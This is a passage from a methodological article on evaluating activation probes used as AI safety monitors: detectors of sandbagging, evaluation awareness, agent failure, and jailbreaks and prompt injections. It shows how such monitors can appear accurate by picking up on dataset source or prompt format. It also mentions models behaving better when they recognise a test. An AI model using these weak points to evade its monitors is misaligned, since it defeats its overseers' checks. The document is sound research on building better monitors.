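Aliasing does not determine which of the two labels a probe will follow on new data. In two other models that Jayabahu trained the same way, Llama-8B and Mistral-7B, the ally-only probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the true bit on rival trials. These models had learned to give rivals one fixed answer whatever the bit was. With one prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were perfect on held-out ally trials, but one scored 0.080 on the rival trials and the other 0.986. Validation on more ally trials could not have distinguished them.

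The same problem arises with truth and source when all the true statements in a collection come from one dataset and all the false ones from another. Adding more single-class datasets does not separate truth from source, because the source still determines the label. It may make the source harder to exploit with a simple rule, but a probe with thousands of weights can still give each dataset its own offset.

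### Which model wrote it

The same problem arises when the domains are language models. Suppose a researcher collects honest answers from one model and deceptive answers from another. Models differ in vocabulary, length and formatting, so a classifier can learn to tell which model wrote an answer instead of whether the answer is honest.

*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, a 2026 workshop paper by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, reports this failure in detectors of sandbagging. The detectors are probes trained on examples of deceptive and honest writing. They use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a piece of text, rather than the activations of the model under suspicion. The detector caught 89% of the sandbagging (95% interval 82% to 94%) when the test mixed text from different models, but 2% (0% to 8%) when honest and deceptive text came from the same model.

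Lin and colleagues found that probes could also separate one model's honest text from another's with high accuracy. Neither set contained any deception, so the probes must have used some other difference between the models. This makes it less likely that the drop occurred simply because deception is harder to spot within one model's writing.

### Benchmark format and evaluation awareness

Researchers also train probes to find out whether a language model can tell a test from real use, an ability they call *evaluation awareness*. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, test results will overstate how safe it is. The training data usually contrast benchmark questions with messages from real users, but benchmark questions tend to have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, that user messages usually lack.

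Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated purpose from format by building all four combinations. Ordinary benchmark questions and real user requests were two of them. For the third, a language model rewrote user requests as benchmark-style questions. For the fourth, Devbunova used the opening lines of conversations in MuTual, a dialogue benchmark, as evaluation prompts in a casual format. The standard probe was trained only on the usual contrast, and the paired probe on all four groups. This is how often each classified a prompt as an evaluation, using layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

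| Prompts | Purpose | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's predictions followed the format in every group. They were almost always right on the kinds of prompt it was trained on and almost always wrong on the other two kinds. Devbunova had matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and user requests, so length does not explain this. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect.

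Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the purpose of a prompt once format no longer predicted it, but the probe could instead have learned to recognise the source collections. Each of the four groups still contains only one class. All the MuTual lines count as evaluation, and everything from the user-request collection counts as deployment. The test prompts came from the same four groups as the training prompts, so the results are consistent with both explanations.

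Another of Devbunova's results gives some reason to doubt that the paired probe detects evaluation in general. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as an evaluation, although researchers use both benchmarks to test safety. Devbunova takes this as a warning against using such probes as general safety monitors. We would also expect this result if the paired probe had learned to recognise particular sources.

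Language models also have difficulty classifying these prompts directly. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 32 models on Devbunova's four groups, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.622. They are more optimistic about probes, since theirs kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 when they rewrote the prompts in a different test set. But those rewrites did not put deployment prompts into benchmark format, so the result does not address the problem Devbunova found.

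### Three diagnostics

A researcher can check a probe for reliance on the source in several ways, which provide different kinds of evidence.

A **source classifier** is a second probe trained on the same activations, but with the dataset as the label. If it has enough training data but does no better than chance on new examples, a linear probe on those activations has little chance of exploiting dataset identity. Success is more common, but it shows only that the source is *decodable*, meaning that a classifier can recover it. Fomin, for example, trains a dataset classifier on the activations for the malicious-prompt collection.

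Even if a classifier can identify which dataset a text came from, the truth probe may not use that information. If the datasets differ only in directions orthogonal to the truth probe's direction w, the source classifier can be perfect while the source has no effect on the truth probe's score. The X-ray study provides stronger evidence than its hospital classifier alone because it also varied the pneumonia rates and found that the networks' performance changed.

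Jayabahu makes a similar distinction between what a probe can decode and what the language model uses. The probes fitted on both kinds of trial recovered the secret bit perfectly from Gemma-2-9B, but adding their direction to the model's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Stronger steering changed many of Qwen2.5-14B's answers, though it might only have biased that model towards one answer.

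An **identity-only baseline** scores each test example by its dataset's base rate in the training data. Its pooled AUROC shows how much of a pooled result could come from dataset identity, as the 0.861 did for the X-rays. Computing it takes a few lines of code and no activations. If every dataset contains only one class, the baseline's AUROC is 1.0.

The baseline describes the test set, not how a particular probe works, so a probe can score below it without using dataset identity at all, like the 0.85 probe in the previous section. A probe that beats the best possible identity-only score must use something besides the dataset, but that could be a finer grouping. Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish inpatient from emergency department X-rays at Mount Sinai with 100% accuracy, and the pneumonia rates in the two groups were 41.1% and 32.8%. A baseline that uses only the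 hospital does not account for this difference.

**Two sources with the same label.** One can compare the true statements from two datasets, A and B, by calculating how often the probe scores one from A above one from B. A probe that responds only to truth, and equally in both datasets, gives about 0.5. In the example with weak evidence of truth, the ideal pooled score gives almost exactly 1, because the base rates put the two groups 4.4 apart. The comparison also works on collections of single-class datasets if at least two of them share a label. For example, one could compare the Enron emails with another harmless set.

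For this test, the researcher has to apply the original probe without refitting it. A new probe trained to separate the two groups is a source classifier, and its success shows only that the groups differ. If the original probe separates them, its scores depend on something other than the label.

A probe that scores one dataset higher than another may still be responding to a legitimate difference. One dataset might contain obvious truths and the other obscure ones, and a probe that measures how confidently the model represents a statement as true would score the first higher. A probe whose scores differ between sources can also still work within each source. The network trained on both hospitals relied heavily on hospital identity but still ranked about 80% of the pairs within Mount Sinai correctly.

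## Scoring each domain separately

Per-domain evaluation computes a separate AUROC for each domain from the scores a probe has already produced, so it needs no retraining or new data. Each AUROC compares only examples from the same domain, which means a probe gains nothing by scoring one dataset above another. This is why the X-ray network scored so much lower within each hospital than on the two combined.

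### Averages and the worst domain

With ten or twenty domains, most readers want a summary, and different summaries can give very different impressions. Suppose a probe has these results on three datasets:

| Dataset | Positives | Negatives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| City facts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.95 |
| Role-play | 100 | 100 | 0.70 |
| Insider trading | 100 | 100 | 0.60 |

Four summaries of these results run from 0.60 to 0.94:

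| Summary | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.75 | How well does the probe do on a dataset picked at random from the collection? |
| Average weighted by positives | 0.90 | How often does a random positive example score above a random negative one from its own dataset? |
| Average weighted by pairs | 0.94 | What share of all within-domain pairs does the probe rank correctly? |
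| Worst domain | 0.60 | How badly does the probe do where it does worst? |

The pair-weighted average is the within-domain AUROC in the formula for the pooled score, so it is the average to use when explaining that score. Here it almost entirely reflects performance on city facts, which supply 98% of the within-domain pairs. The plain average makes more sense if the datasets represent different situations that matter equally. A developer who needs the detector to work in every situation should look at the score for the worst domain.

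Summary figures don't replace the full list of per-dataset scores. A plain average of 0.75 could come from two datasets at 0.95 and one at 0.35, which is well below chance.

### Hospitals as domains

Medical statisticians had the same problem testing risk models on patients from many hospitals. In *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* (2014), van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues argue that the right measure depends on where people make the decision. Doctors usually choose which of their own centre's patients to treat, so a useful model has to distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk patients within a centre.

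Their example is a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury from the patient's age, motor response and pupil reactions. They tested it on 2,081 patients in 35 European centres and measured concordance, which extends AUROC to outcomes that include the time of an event. Concordance was 0.80 overall, and the middle half of the values for individual centres ran from 0.70 to 0.81.

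The average within-centre concordance was 0.75 with equal weights and 0.84 when more precise estimates were given more weight. The overall figure of 0.80 therefore looks too high or too low depending on the weights. A few centres strongly influenced some of the averages. One treated 494 of the patients, and another had 107 of the 553 deaths.

Van Klaveren and colleagues recommend a random-effects meta-analysis, which estimates the mean and how much the true values vary between centres. It gave a mean of 0.77 and a 95% prediction interval of 0.60 to 0.95 for a new centre. A similar interval for a probe would be informative, but it assumes that the new dataset resembles the old ones as one hospital in a trial resembles another. That is doubtful for a handful of datasets that different people built for different purposes.

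Meisner, Parikh and Kerr (2017), in *Biomarker Combinations for Diagnosis and Prognosis in Multicenter Studies*, recommend the centre-adjusted AUC, which Janes and Pepe had proposed earlier. It weights each centre's AUC by that centre's share of the cases, like the average weighted by positives above. It is also the area under the ROC curve obtained when each centre sets its own threshold so that all centres have the same false positive rate.

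They also worked out when ignoring the centre distorts the result. If centres differ only in how common the disease is, the pooled AUC matches the centre-adjusted one. If they differ only in their measurements, perhaps because they store samples differently, the pooled AUC tends to be too low. If they differ in both, the pooled AUC can be too high or too low, depending on whether readings are higher where the disease is more common. In their simulations of this last case, it tended to be too high when training had also ignored the centre, which is how researchers usually train probes.

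Unequal base rates therefore distort a pooled AUROC only when the probe's scores also shift between datasets for reasons unrelated to the label.

Meisner and colleagues also suggest giving each centre its own constant when training the logistic regression. The constants absorb the differences in disease rates between centres, so the weights only have to account for differences within centres. The constants aren't needed to rank patients within a centre. On kidney injury data from six hospitals, separate constants made almost no difference, with a centre-adjusted AUC of 0.682 with them and 0.681 without. But that model combined only three biomarkers, which offer far fewer ways to encode the source than thousands of activations do.

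### Mathematics problems as domains

Several studies report that probes can predict whether a language model's attempt at a problem will succeed, sometimes from its first few tokens, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95. A probe might achieve this just by detecting which problems are hard.

Bulut measured how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether a solution is correct, using 192,315 solutions that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 91,573 mathematics problems. Each solution's score was the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. This score is crude, since 92% of the problems had only one other attempt, and it doesn't use the text of the question or the solution. Its AUROC was still 0.873, well inside the range that studies report for probes.

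Bulut then reconstructed the closest published result, in which a probe reads the activations at the very start of an attempt. The data came from a smaller reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had attempted each of 128 problems 256 times. After four tokens, the probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. This is how the same probe did within problems:

| Evaluation after four tokens | AUROC | 95% interval |
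|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 8 attempts at each of 128 problems | 0.849 | 0.735 to 0.919 |
| Within problem, weighted by failures | 0.496 | 0.466 to 0.527 |
| Within problem, weighted by pairs | 0.515 | 0.481 to 0.562 |

The within-problem figures use all 256 attempts at the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures. Both are indistinguishable from chance, and they stayed close to it at nine later points, up to 512 tokens. The pooled AUROC fell to 0.586 after 16 tokens and about 0.55 after 32. Bulut attributes the early success to information from the prompt about which problem the model is working on, which is still present in the first activations but fades as the model writes.

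A probe trained on pooled data might miss a within-problem signal because difficulty predicts the label much better. To check this, Bulut subtracted each problem's average activation before training a new probe, which removes most of what identifies the problem. The new probe was still at chance after four tokens (0.490). It reached 0.556 after 32 tokens (interval 0.522 to 0.588), then fell to between 0.52 and 0.54.

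When each problem had its own probe, the signal was strongest in three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92 after four tokens. These three accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of the three problems, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model sometimes answered without reasoning first. The probes therefore found some information about the attempt, though little on average. Bulut ran these checks after seeing the main results, so they are weaker evidence than the analyses planned in advance.

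When a model attempts each problem only once, researchers can still test whether the probe's signals improve on a baseline that uses only the question. Bulut ran this test on two small models, with the analysis fixed beforehand. The baseline had an AUROC of 0.83 on held-out problems, and adding signals from the first 512 tokens raised it to 0.85. The 95% interval for the gain was −0.054 to +0.167, so a moderate improvement remains possible.

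The within-problem results come from one model and cover only mathematics. Bulut also had to recompute the activations with a compressed copy of the model, which may have made a weak signal harder to detect. Results might differ for larger models, or for probes that read the activations where a model states an intermediate answer.

### Tasks for agents as domains

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in agents, language models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Failed runs can be expensive, so developers want to predict failure early and stop those runs. The AUROCs reported for published predictors are often between 0.85 and 0.94.

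In this study, each domain is one model's repeated attempts at one task. In its first example, which uses real runs, an agent solved one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. Scoring every run by its task's failure rate gives a pooled AUROC of 0.90, as in the earlier example.

They then tried this on 80,036 programming runs by three Llama-3 models. A "difficulty oracle", which scores each run by how often that model fails that task, had an AUROC of 0.945 when tasks were pooled and exactly 0.5 within tasks. For the pooled figure, they left the current run out of the failure rate so that its outcome could not affect its own score.

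Leaving out the current attempt when calculating its score would distort the within-task AUROC, however. Suppose six of ten attempts at a task succeed. The other nine attempts include five successes if the current one succeeded, and six if it failed. Every failed attempt would therefore score higher than every successful one, for a within-task AUROC of 0. The authors avoid this by giving all attempts at a task the same score when they compute the within-task AUROC.

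Predictors that do observe the run were not much better within a task. On a benchmark with 17 models and ten kinds of task, their AUROC was 0.73 to 0.75 pooled but 0.50 to 0.54 within task. A predictor given only the kind of task and the difficulty level assigned by the benchmark's creators had a pooled AUROC of 0.826. A leaderboard based on pooled AUROC would therefore rank it above predictors that observe the run.

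Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also trained linear probes on the activations of two open models after one, three, five and ten turns. The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for one model and 0.509 for the other. For the first model, they had enough data to detect an AUROC of about 0.554, so a strong early signal is unlikely but a weak one remains possible. Three simple measures of how long the run had been going had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe, but were also at chance within task.

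Signs of failure appear later in some runs. In a fixed set of programming runs that all lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC of a predictor based on the agent's behaviour rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Failures were also easier to predict for weaker models. Among the 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest.

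### Why predicting difficulty can still be useful

A difficulty predictor can identify tasks that are likely to fail, but not whether a particular attempt is failing. That is enough for deciding which tasks to attempt. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated this by replaying recorded runs of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 500 programming tasks with a limit of two million tokens. Taking the tasks in turn solved 53 of them on average. Starting with tasks that another model had solved often and that used few tokens solved about 167. Choosing tasks with perfect knowledge of the success rates would have solved 173. The simulation assumed that each task's average token use was known in advance, so the gain in practice could be smaller.

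Deciding whether to stop a run requires the second claim to be true. In a similar simulation with the other open model, adding a monitor that stopped unpromising runs did not increase the number of tasks solved. In simulations of better monitors, stopping runs began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, and about 0.93 with five million. Early monitors in the study reached only 0.50 to 0.55.

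A probe for false statements may recognise only the topics on which a model often makes mistakes. Such a probe can help decide which answers to send to a fact-checker, but it cannot identify which of two answers on the same topic is false.

### Domains with only one class

Per-domain averages leave out single-class datasets, so for Fomin's collection an average would cover only six of the 17 datasets. In the Llama-3 programming runs, only 22% of model-task combinations had both a success and a failure. The within-task results therefore apply directly only to tasks of intermediate difficulty for a given model, not to tasks it always solves or always fails.

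When the domain is a task, more attempts can help produce both outcomes. If a model succeeds with probability q, the chance that r independent attempts include both a success and a failure is 1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ. For a task that the model solves 10% of the time, this chance is 27% with three attempts and 65% with ten. More Enron emails would only add harmless examples.

For single-class datasets, an error rate at a fixed threshold does not show whether a probe can separate the two classes. A probe that recognises Enron emails and gives them all low scores would have a false alarm rate of zero on them, but it might still be unable to tell a harmless email from a malicious one written in the same style.

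### Where one domain ends

The result also depends on how the researcher draws the boundaries between domains. If datasets A and B in the 0.90 example had been published as a single dataset, the identity-only score would have a per-domain AUROC of 0.90. A dataset that mixes topics with different base rates has the same problem, as do the Mount Sinai X-rays, which came from two departments.

Changing how runs are grouped can reverse a finding. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe an earlier study by Mehtiyev and Assunção of 9,374 runs by programming agents. Failed runs were longer than successful ones within a single agent, but the relationship often reversed when different agents were compared on the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore hold both the model and the task fixed. If they had grouped runs by task alone, a predictor could have improved its within-task AUROC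 by recognising which model was running.

Finer domains remove more of these shortcuts, but each one contains fewer pairs. They can also remove differences the probe ought to detect, as the narrower zones did in the gold deposits example. How the probe will be used is a reasonable guide to how fine the domains should be, as it was for the hospitals. If a monitor has to choose between answers to the same question, each question should be its own domain. However fine the domains are, a probe can still use a cue that happens to separate the classes within one dataset, and only testing on other datasets can expose this.

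### Noise in small domains

An AUROC based on a few dozen examples can be far from 0.5 by luck. If a probe's scores have no relation to the labels, every way of assigning the labels to the ranked examples is equally likely. With P positives, N negatives and no ties, this gives a standard error of

standard error at chance = √[ (P + N + 1) / (12 × P × N) ]

For 25 positives and 25 negatives, this is √(51/7,500), or about 0.08. The last column shows the range that should contain about 95% of the results from a useless probe:

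| Positives | Negatives | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 0.13 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.08 | 0.34 to 0.66 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.46 to 0.54 |

The noise in a domain's score depends largely on the number of examples in its smaller class. A score from 5 positives and 95 negatives is about as noisy as one from 10 of each, even though it uses five times as many examples.

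Averaging over domains reduces the noise. With twenty independent domains of 25 positives and 25 negatives, the standard error of the average at chance is 0.018, so the average can be informative even when no single AUROC is. The lowest and highest AUROCs remain unreliable. If the probe were useless in all twenty domains, we would still expect them to be about 0.35 and 0.65. The worst domain in a long list may therefore rank last partly by chance.

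When looking for problems with a strong signal, Bulut checked for this by shuffling the labels within each problem. The highest AUROC among the 22 problems then ranged from 0.53 to 0.76. Of the three problems that stood out, two had AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.92, well above that range, and the third was just above it at 0.78.

One remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each domain's estimate towards the overall average. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* (van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2019) tested a version of this on 40 simulated centres, each with 200 patients and an event rate of about 15%. Shrinkage reduced the typical error of the estimates from 0.047 to 0.028.

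But the shrunken estimates were too high for the weakest centre, averaging about 0.715 when its true concordance was 0.664. Their typical error there was 0.057, no better than the 0.055 of the ordinary estimates. Doubling the number of patients per centre reduced both the noise in the ordinary estimates and the bias from shrinkage.

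## Holding out whole datasets

A probe can rank statements perfectly within every dataset in its training data and still be useless on the next one. Suppose that a different direction in activation space separates true from false in each dataset. In dataset k, true statements lie at +u_k and false ones at −u_k, where u_k has length 1 and is at right angles to the direction for every other dataset. For city facts, u_k might encode how often two names occur together, and for messages from a simulated trader, how formal the wording is. Now take a probe whose weights are the sum of all these directions:

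w = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_K

On a statement from dataset k, every term except the u_k term contributes zero, so true statements score +1 and false ones score −1. The pooled AUROC and every per-domain AUROC are therefore 1.0. In a new dataset where another orthogonal direction separates true from false, every statement scores 0, so all pairs are ties and the AUROC is 0.5.

This failure does not involve dataset identity. If half the statements in every dataset are true, the identity-only baseline is 0.5 and does not reveal it. Vectors with 4,096 entries allow up to 4,096 such directions at right angles to one another. Logistic regression would also find these weights, because adding u_k lowers the loss on dataset k without raising it on the others.

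| What the probe uses | Pooled AUROC | Per-domain AUROC | AUROC on a new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset identity (90% and 10% true) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A separate direction for each dataset | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| One direction shared by all datasets | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second and third probes differ only in the last column. Real probes probably fall between the two, with some of the signal shared across datasets and the rest specific to each dataset.

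### The procedure

Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, or LODO, measures performance on datasets that are absent from the training data. It has six steps:

1. Merge datasets that are close relatives. Fomin merged two sets of password-extraction attempts because they use the same system prompt.
2. Set one dataset aside completely.
3. Fit everything on the remaining datasets, including the rescaling of the activations, the probe's weights and any threshold.
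4. Score every example in the dataset that was set aside.
5. Put it back and repeat with the next dataset until each has had its turn.
6. Report a result for every dataset, using an error rate where the dataset has only one class.

With K datasets, this produces K different probes. In the example above, the probe tested on dataset k lacks the direction u_k, so its AUROC on that dataset is 0.5.

Machine learning researchers who study transfer between domains have long left out one domain at a time, a practice that predates its use on probes. Azaria and Mitchell did the same with topics. In *Beyond the Fold*, Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026) use five video datasets for detecting facial muscle movements as the domains. They point out that LODO has the practical advantage of involving no random split. When they repeatedly divided the people in one dataset into three random folds, the F1 score,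 which combines missed detections and false alarms, had an average 95% margin of ±0.065, wider than the entire range of the published results they compared.

Step 3 is easy to violate. For the comparison between language models, Fomin chose the layer and token position with the best overall LODO accuracy, so the held-out datasets influenced the probe's design. This probably makes the LODO accuracies slightly too high.

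### Malicious prompts from 17 sources

Fomin applied LODO to the collection of 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, or 17 after the merger. The malicious prompts include jailbreaks, which try to make a model ignore its safety rules, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material such as emails or the output of a tool. A logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B had a pooled AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation but 0.912 under LODO. Three other models showed drops of a similar size or larger:

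| Model | Cross-validation | LODO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

A shortage of training data cannot explain the gap. Five-fold cross-validation trains each probe on 80% of the prompts, while LODO trains each on at least 85%, even when the largest dataset is left out.

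Six of the datasets have official test splits, which allows a comparison for each source. The middle column gives accuracy on new prompts when the source was in the training data, and the last column gives accuracy when it was absent. The two columns use somewhat different samples of prompts.

| Dataset | Malicious | Familiar source | Held-out source |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
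| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The largest drop, 25 points, is on jayavibhav, which is half malicious, so single-class test sets don't fully explain the drops. On the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA, the size-weighted average gap between cross-validation and LODO was 12.5 points.

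These accuracies use a fixed threshold of 0.5, so a drop could mean that the probe ranks prompts badly or that its scores have shifted as a group. Both seem to have happened on BIPIA, where the probe classified only 63.1% of prompts correctly but would have reached 95.3% by flagging every one. The best threshold there was 0.01, which suggests that the scores had shifted down, and the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was only 0.655. On jayavibhav, the best threshold would have improved F1 by less than a point, so the drop is probably due to poor ranking.

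Results for individual datasets were also hard to predict. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist mainly of direct harmful requests, but the probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench. It detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool responses, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none of them.

### Looking for the cause

A natural explanation is that the probe relies on dataset identity, which is no longer a useful cue when the dataset is new. The cue was available, since a classifier on the same activations identified the source dataset correctly 89% of the time. To find out which parts of the probe depended on particular datasets, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each activation vector as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. This one had 131,072 features, with about 47 active per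 token. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept.

Fomin trained a probe on these features and measured how well each weight survived the removal of a dataset. If w_j is the weight of feature j in the probe trained on everything, and w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight without dataset i, then the *retention* of the feature is

r_j = the smallest value, over all i, of w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w_j

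A retention near 1 means that the weight doesn't depend much on any single dataset. If a weight fell from 2.0 to 0.06 without jayavibhav, its retention would be 0.03, and one feature did have a retention that low. A negative retention means that the weight changed sign.

Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin classed these as shortcuts. On Gemma-3-27B there were 22. The number depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, it rises from 14% of the 50 features at a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Low retention can also have another cause, since a feature that detects a real kind of attack would lose most of its weight if only one dataset contained that attack.

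Eight of the 14 features were active about equally often on malicious and harmless prompts. The other six were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts, so simply checking how well each feature separated the classes would have missed their dependence on one dataset.

Deleting these 14 features barely changed the results on held-out datasets. The average AUROC over the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried much the same information. If the 14 features caused the gap, deleting them should have made more difference, so Fomin rightly concludes, "we therefore do not claim shortcuts cause the gap."

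A second test used the raw activations. Fomin took the 16 directions most useful for identifying the dataset and removed them from every activation vector:

x′ = x − U Uᵀ x

where the columns of U are the 16 directions. A new probe trained on x′ did slightly worse under LODO, by 1.75 points overall. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The small average conceals very large changes, with LLMail, a set of injected emails, gaining 21.4 points and InjecAgent losing 34.4. The original probe also had 9.2% of its weight vector in the space of those 16 directions, compared with 0.4% expected by chance.

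The information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information that helps detect attacks. This makes sense if, for example, the format of a tool response identifies InjecAgent and also helps a probe find the injection. But removing directions doesn't show why the original probe failed, and Fomin doesn't present the overlap as proof of a cause.

None of the seven attempted fixes came close to closing the gap. The changes are in points of overall LODO accuracy:

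| Fix | Change |
|---|---|
| Remove the 16 dataset directions | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
| Balance the classes within datasets | 0.0 |
| Train against a classifier that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Delete the 22 low-retention features (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

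It is not surprising that the weighting schemes failed, since HarmBench has no harmless examples and reweighting cannot add them. Training against a dataset classifier gave unstable results, though Fomin notes that a better configuration may exist.

### What the 0.912 counts

The LODO figure of 0.912 is still a pooled AUROC. Fomin scored each dataset with the probe trained without it, then computed one AUROC over all the scores. We can calculate from the datasets' sizes and malicious shares that only about 56 million of the 2.7 billion pairs are within-domain, so λ is about 0.02. If every probe ranked the pairs within its held-out dataset perfectly instead of at chance, the pooled score would rise by only 0.01.

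So holding out datasets changes which probe scores each prompt, but not which pairs of prompts are compared. The 0.912 mostly measures whether a malicious prompt from one held-out dataset scores above a harmless prompt from another. Similar style between held-out and training datasets can raise that number. When OpenOrca is held out, for example, the probe has still learned from Dolly, another collection of ordinary instructions, that text of this kind is harmless.

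In the other 98% of pairs, the two scores also come from two different probes. The probe that scored the Enron emails was trained without Enron, and the one that scored the Mosscap attacks was trained without Mosscap. Nobody would deploy this combination, and one probe's scores may run higher than another's for reasons unrelated to the prompts.

Such differences can make a pooled score too low. Suppose a classifier ignores its input and outputs the share of positives in its training data, and we test it on ten positive and ten negative examples, holding out one at a time and training on the other 19. When the held-out example is positive, nine of the other 19 are positive, so the classifier outputs 0.47. When the held-out example is negative, ten of the other 19 are positive, so it outputs 0.53. Every positive example scores below every negative one, so the pooled AUROC is 0, although a classifier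 that ignores its input should get 0.5.

Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007) described this problem in biological data in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*. Holding out extra examples of one class makes that class rarer in the training data and more common in the test data. They found that the resulting bias can be substantial when the classes are hard to distinguish, and is larger and more frequent for AUROC than for error rates.

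Single-class datasets make the effect extreme. With Enron held out, 52% of the remaining prompts in Fomin's collection are malicious, and with Mosscap held out, 41% are. The classifier that ignores its input would therefore score Enron's harmless emails above Mosscap's attacks. Its pooled LODO AUROC over the whole collection would be about 0.03.

Fomin's probes avoid this problem because training gives the two classes equal total weight regardless of how many examples each has. But the probes still differ in other ways. Holding out Enron removes thousands of harmless emails, while the malicious emails in LLMail and BIPIA stay in the training data. This probably raises the scores of the Enron emails. If so, the low AUROC reflects a real weakness, since a deployed probe could also be given harmless emails from a new source. The pooled score doesn't distinguish such weaknesses from arbitrary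 differences in scale between the probes.

The usual remedy is to compare only scores from the same fold. Mozaffari and Nadi (2026), in *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles*, do this for classifiers of eye movements. They compute an AUROC in each test fold, then average the AUROCs, weighting each by the fold's number of positive-negative pairs. In LODO, this gives a weighted average of the held-out datasets' AUROCs.

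This average still leaves out the single-class datasets. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) describes leaving out one positive and one negative example together, so that a single classifier scores both. Holding out datasets two at a time could work the same way. It would take 136 probes for 17 datasets, which is practical with logistic regression, and would allow a fair comparison between Enron and Mosscap. But the pairs would still be cross-domain, so a probe could get them right by recognising a familiar style.

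If a detector will be used on text from a new source, the plain average over datasets is usually closer to what a developer needs than the pair-weighted average.

### Averaging over the held-out datasets

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, report both kinds of summary. Their main subject is how typing errors affect probes, but they also ran LODO on 29 datasets with 168,440 prompts, again using Llama-3.1-8B. Seven of the datasets contained both classes. The table gives the pooled AUROC over those seven and the plain average of their separate AUROCs:

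| What the probe reads | Pooled | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the user's message, linear | 0.796 | 0.814 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens, linear | 0.845 | 0.863 |
| All tokens equally, small neural network | 0.747 | 0.844 |
| All tokens, with learned weights (attention) | 0.810 | 0.918 |
| All tokens, keeping the strongest responses (MultiMax) | 0.839 | 0.879 |

The average is higher than the pooled score for every probe, the reverse of the X-ray result. The probes had not been trained on these datasets, so they could not have learned which ones contained more attacks.

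The summaries also rank the probes differently. The linear probe on the last 16 tokens has the highest pooled AUROC, while the attention probe has the highest average AUROC and the third-highest pooled AUROC. David and colleagues conclude that the nonlinear probes rank examples well within each dataset but produce scores that are not comparable across folds. The difference between pooled and average AUROC doesn't measure that problem exactly, because even a single probe can score one whole dataset too high. The order of the averages is also uncertain, because each average covers seven datasets, and the standard deviations across them were 0.06 to 0.16.

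A stricter measure shows a much larger drop. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless prompts, the single-token linear probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts in cross-validation, but an average of 38.9% on the seven held-out datasets. David and colleagues chose a new threshold for each held-out dataset, so a shift in the scores can't explain this drop. Detection rates ranged from 0.5% on AgentDojo, which has too few harmless prompts to set such a threshold precisely, to 93.5% on SafeGuard.

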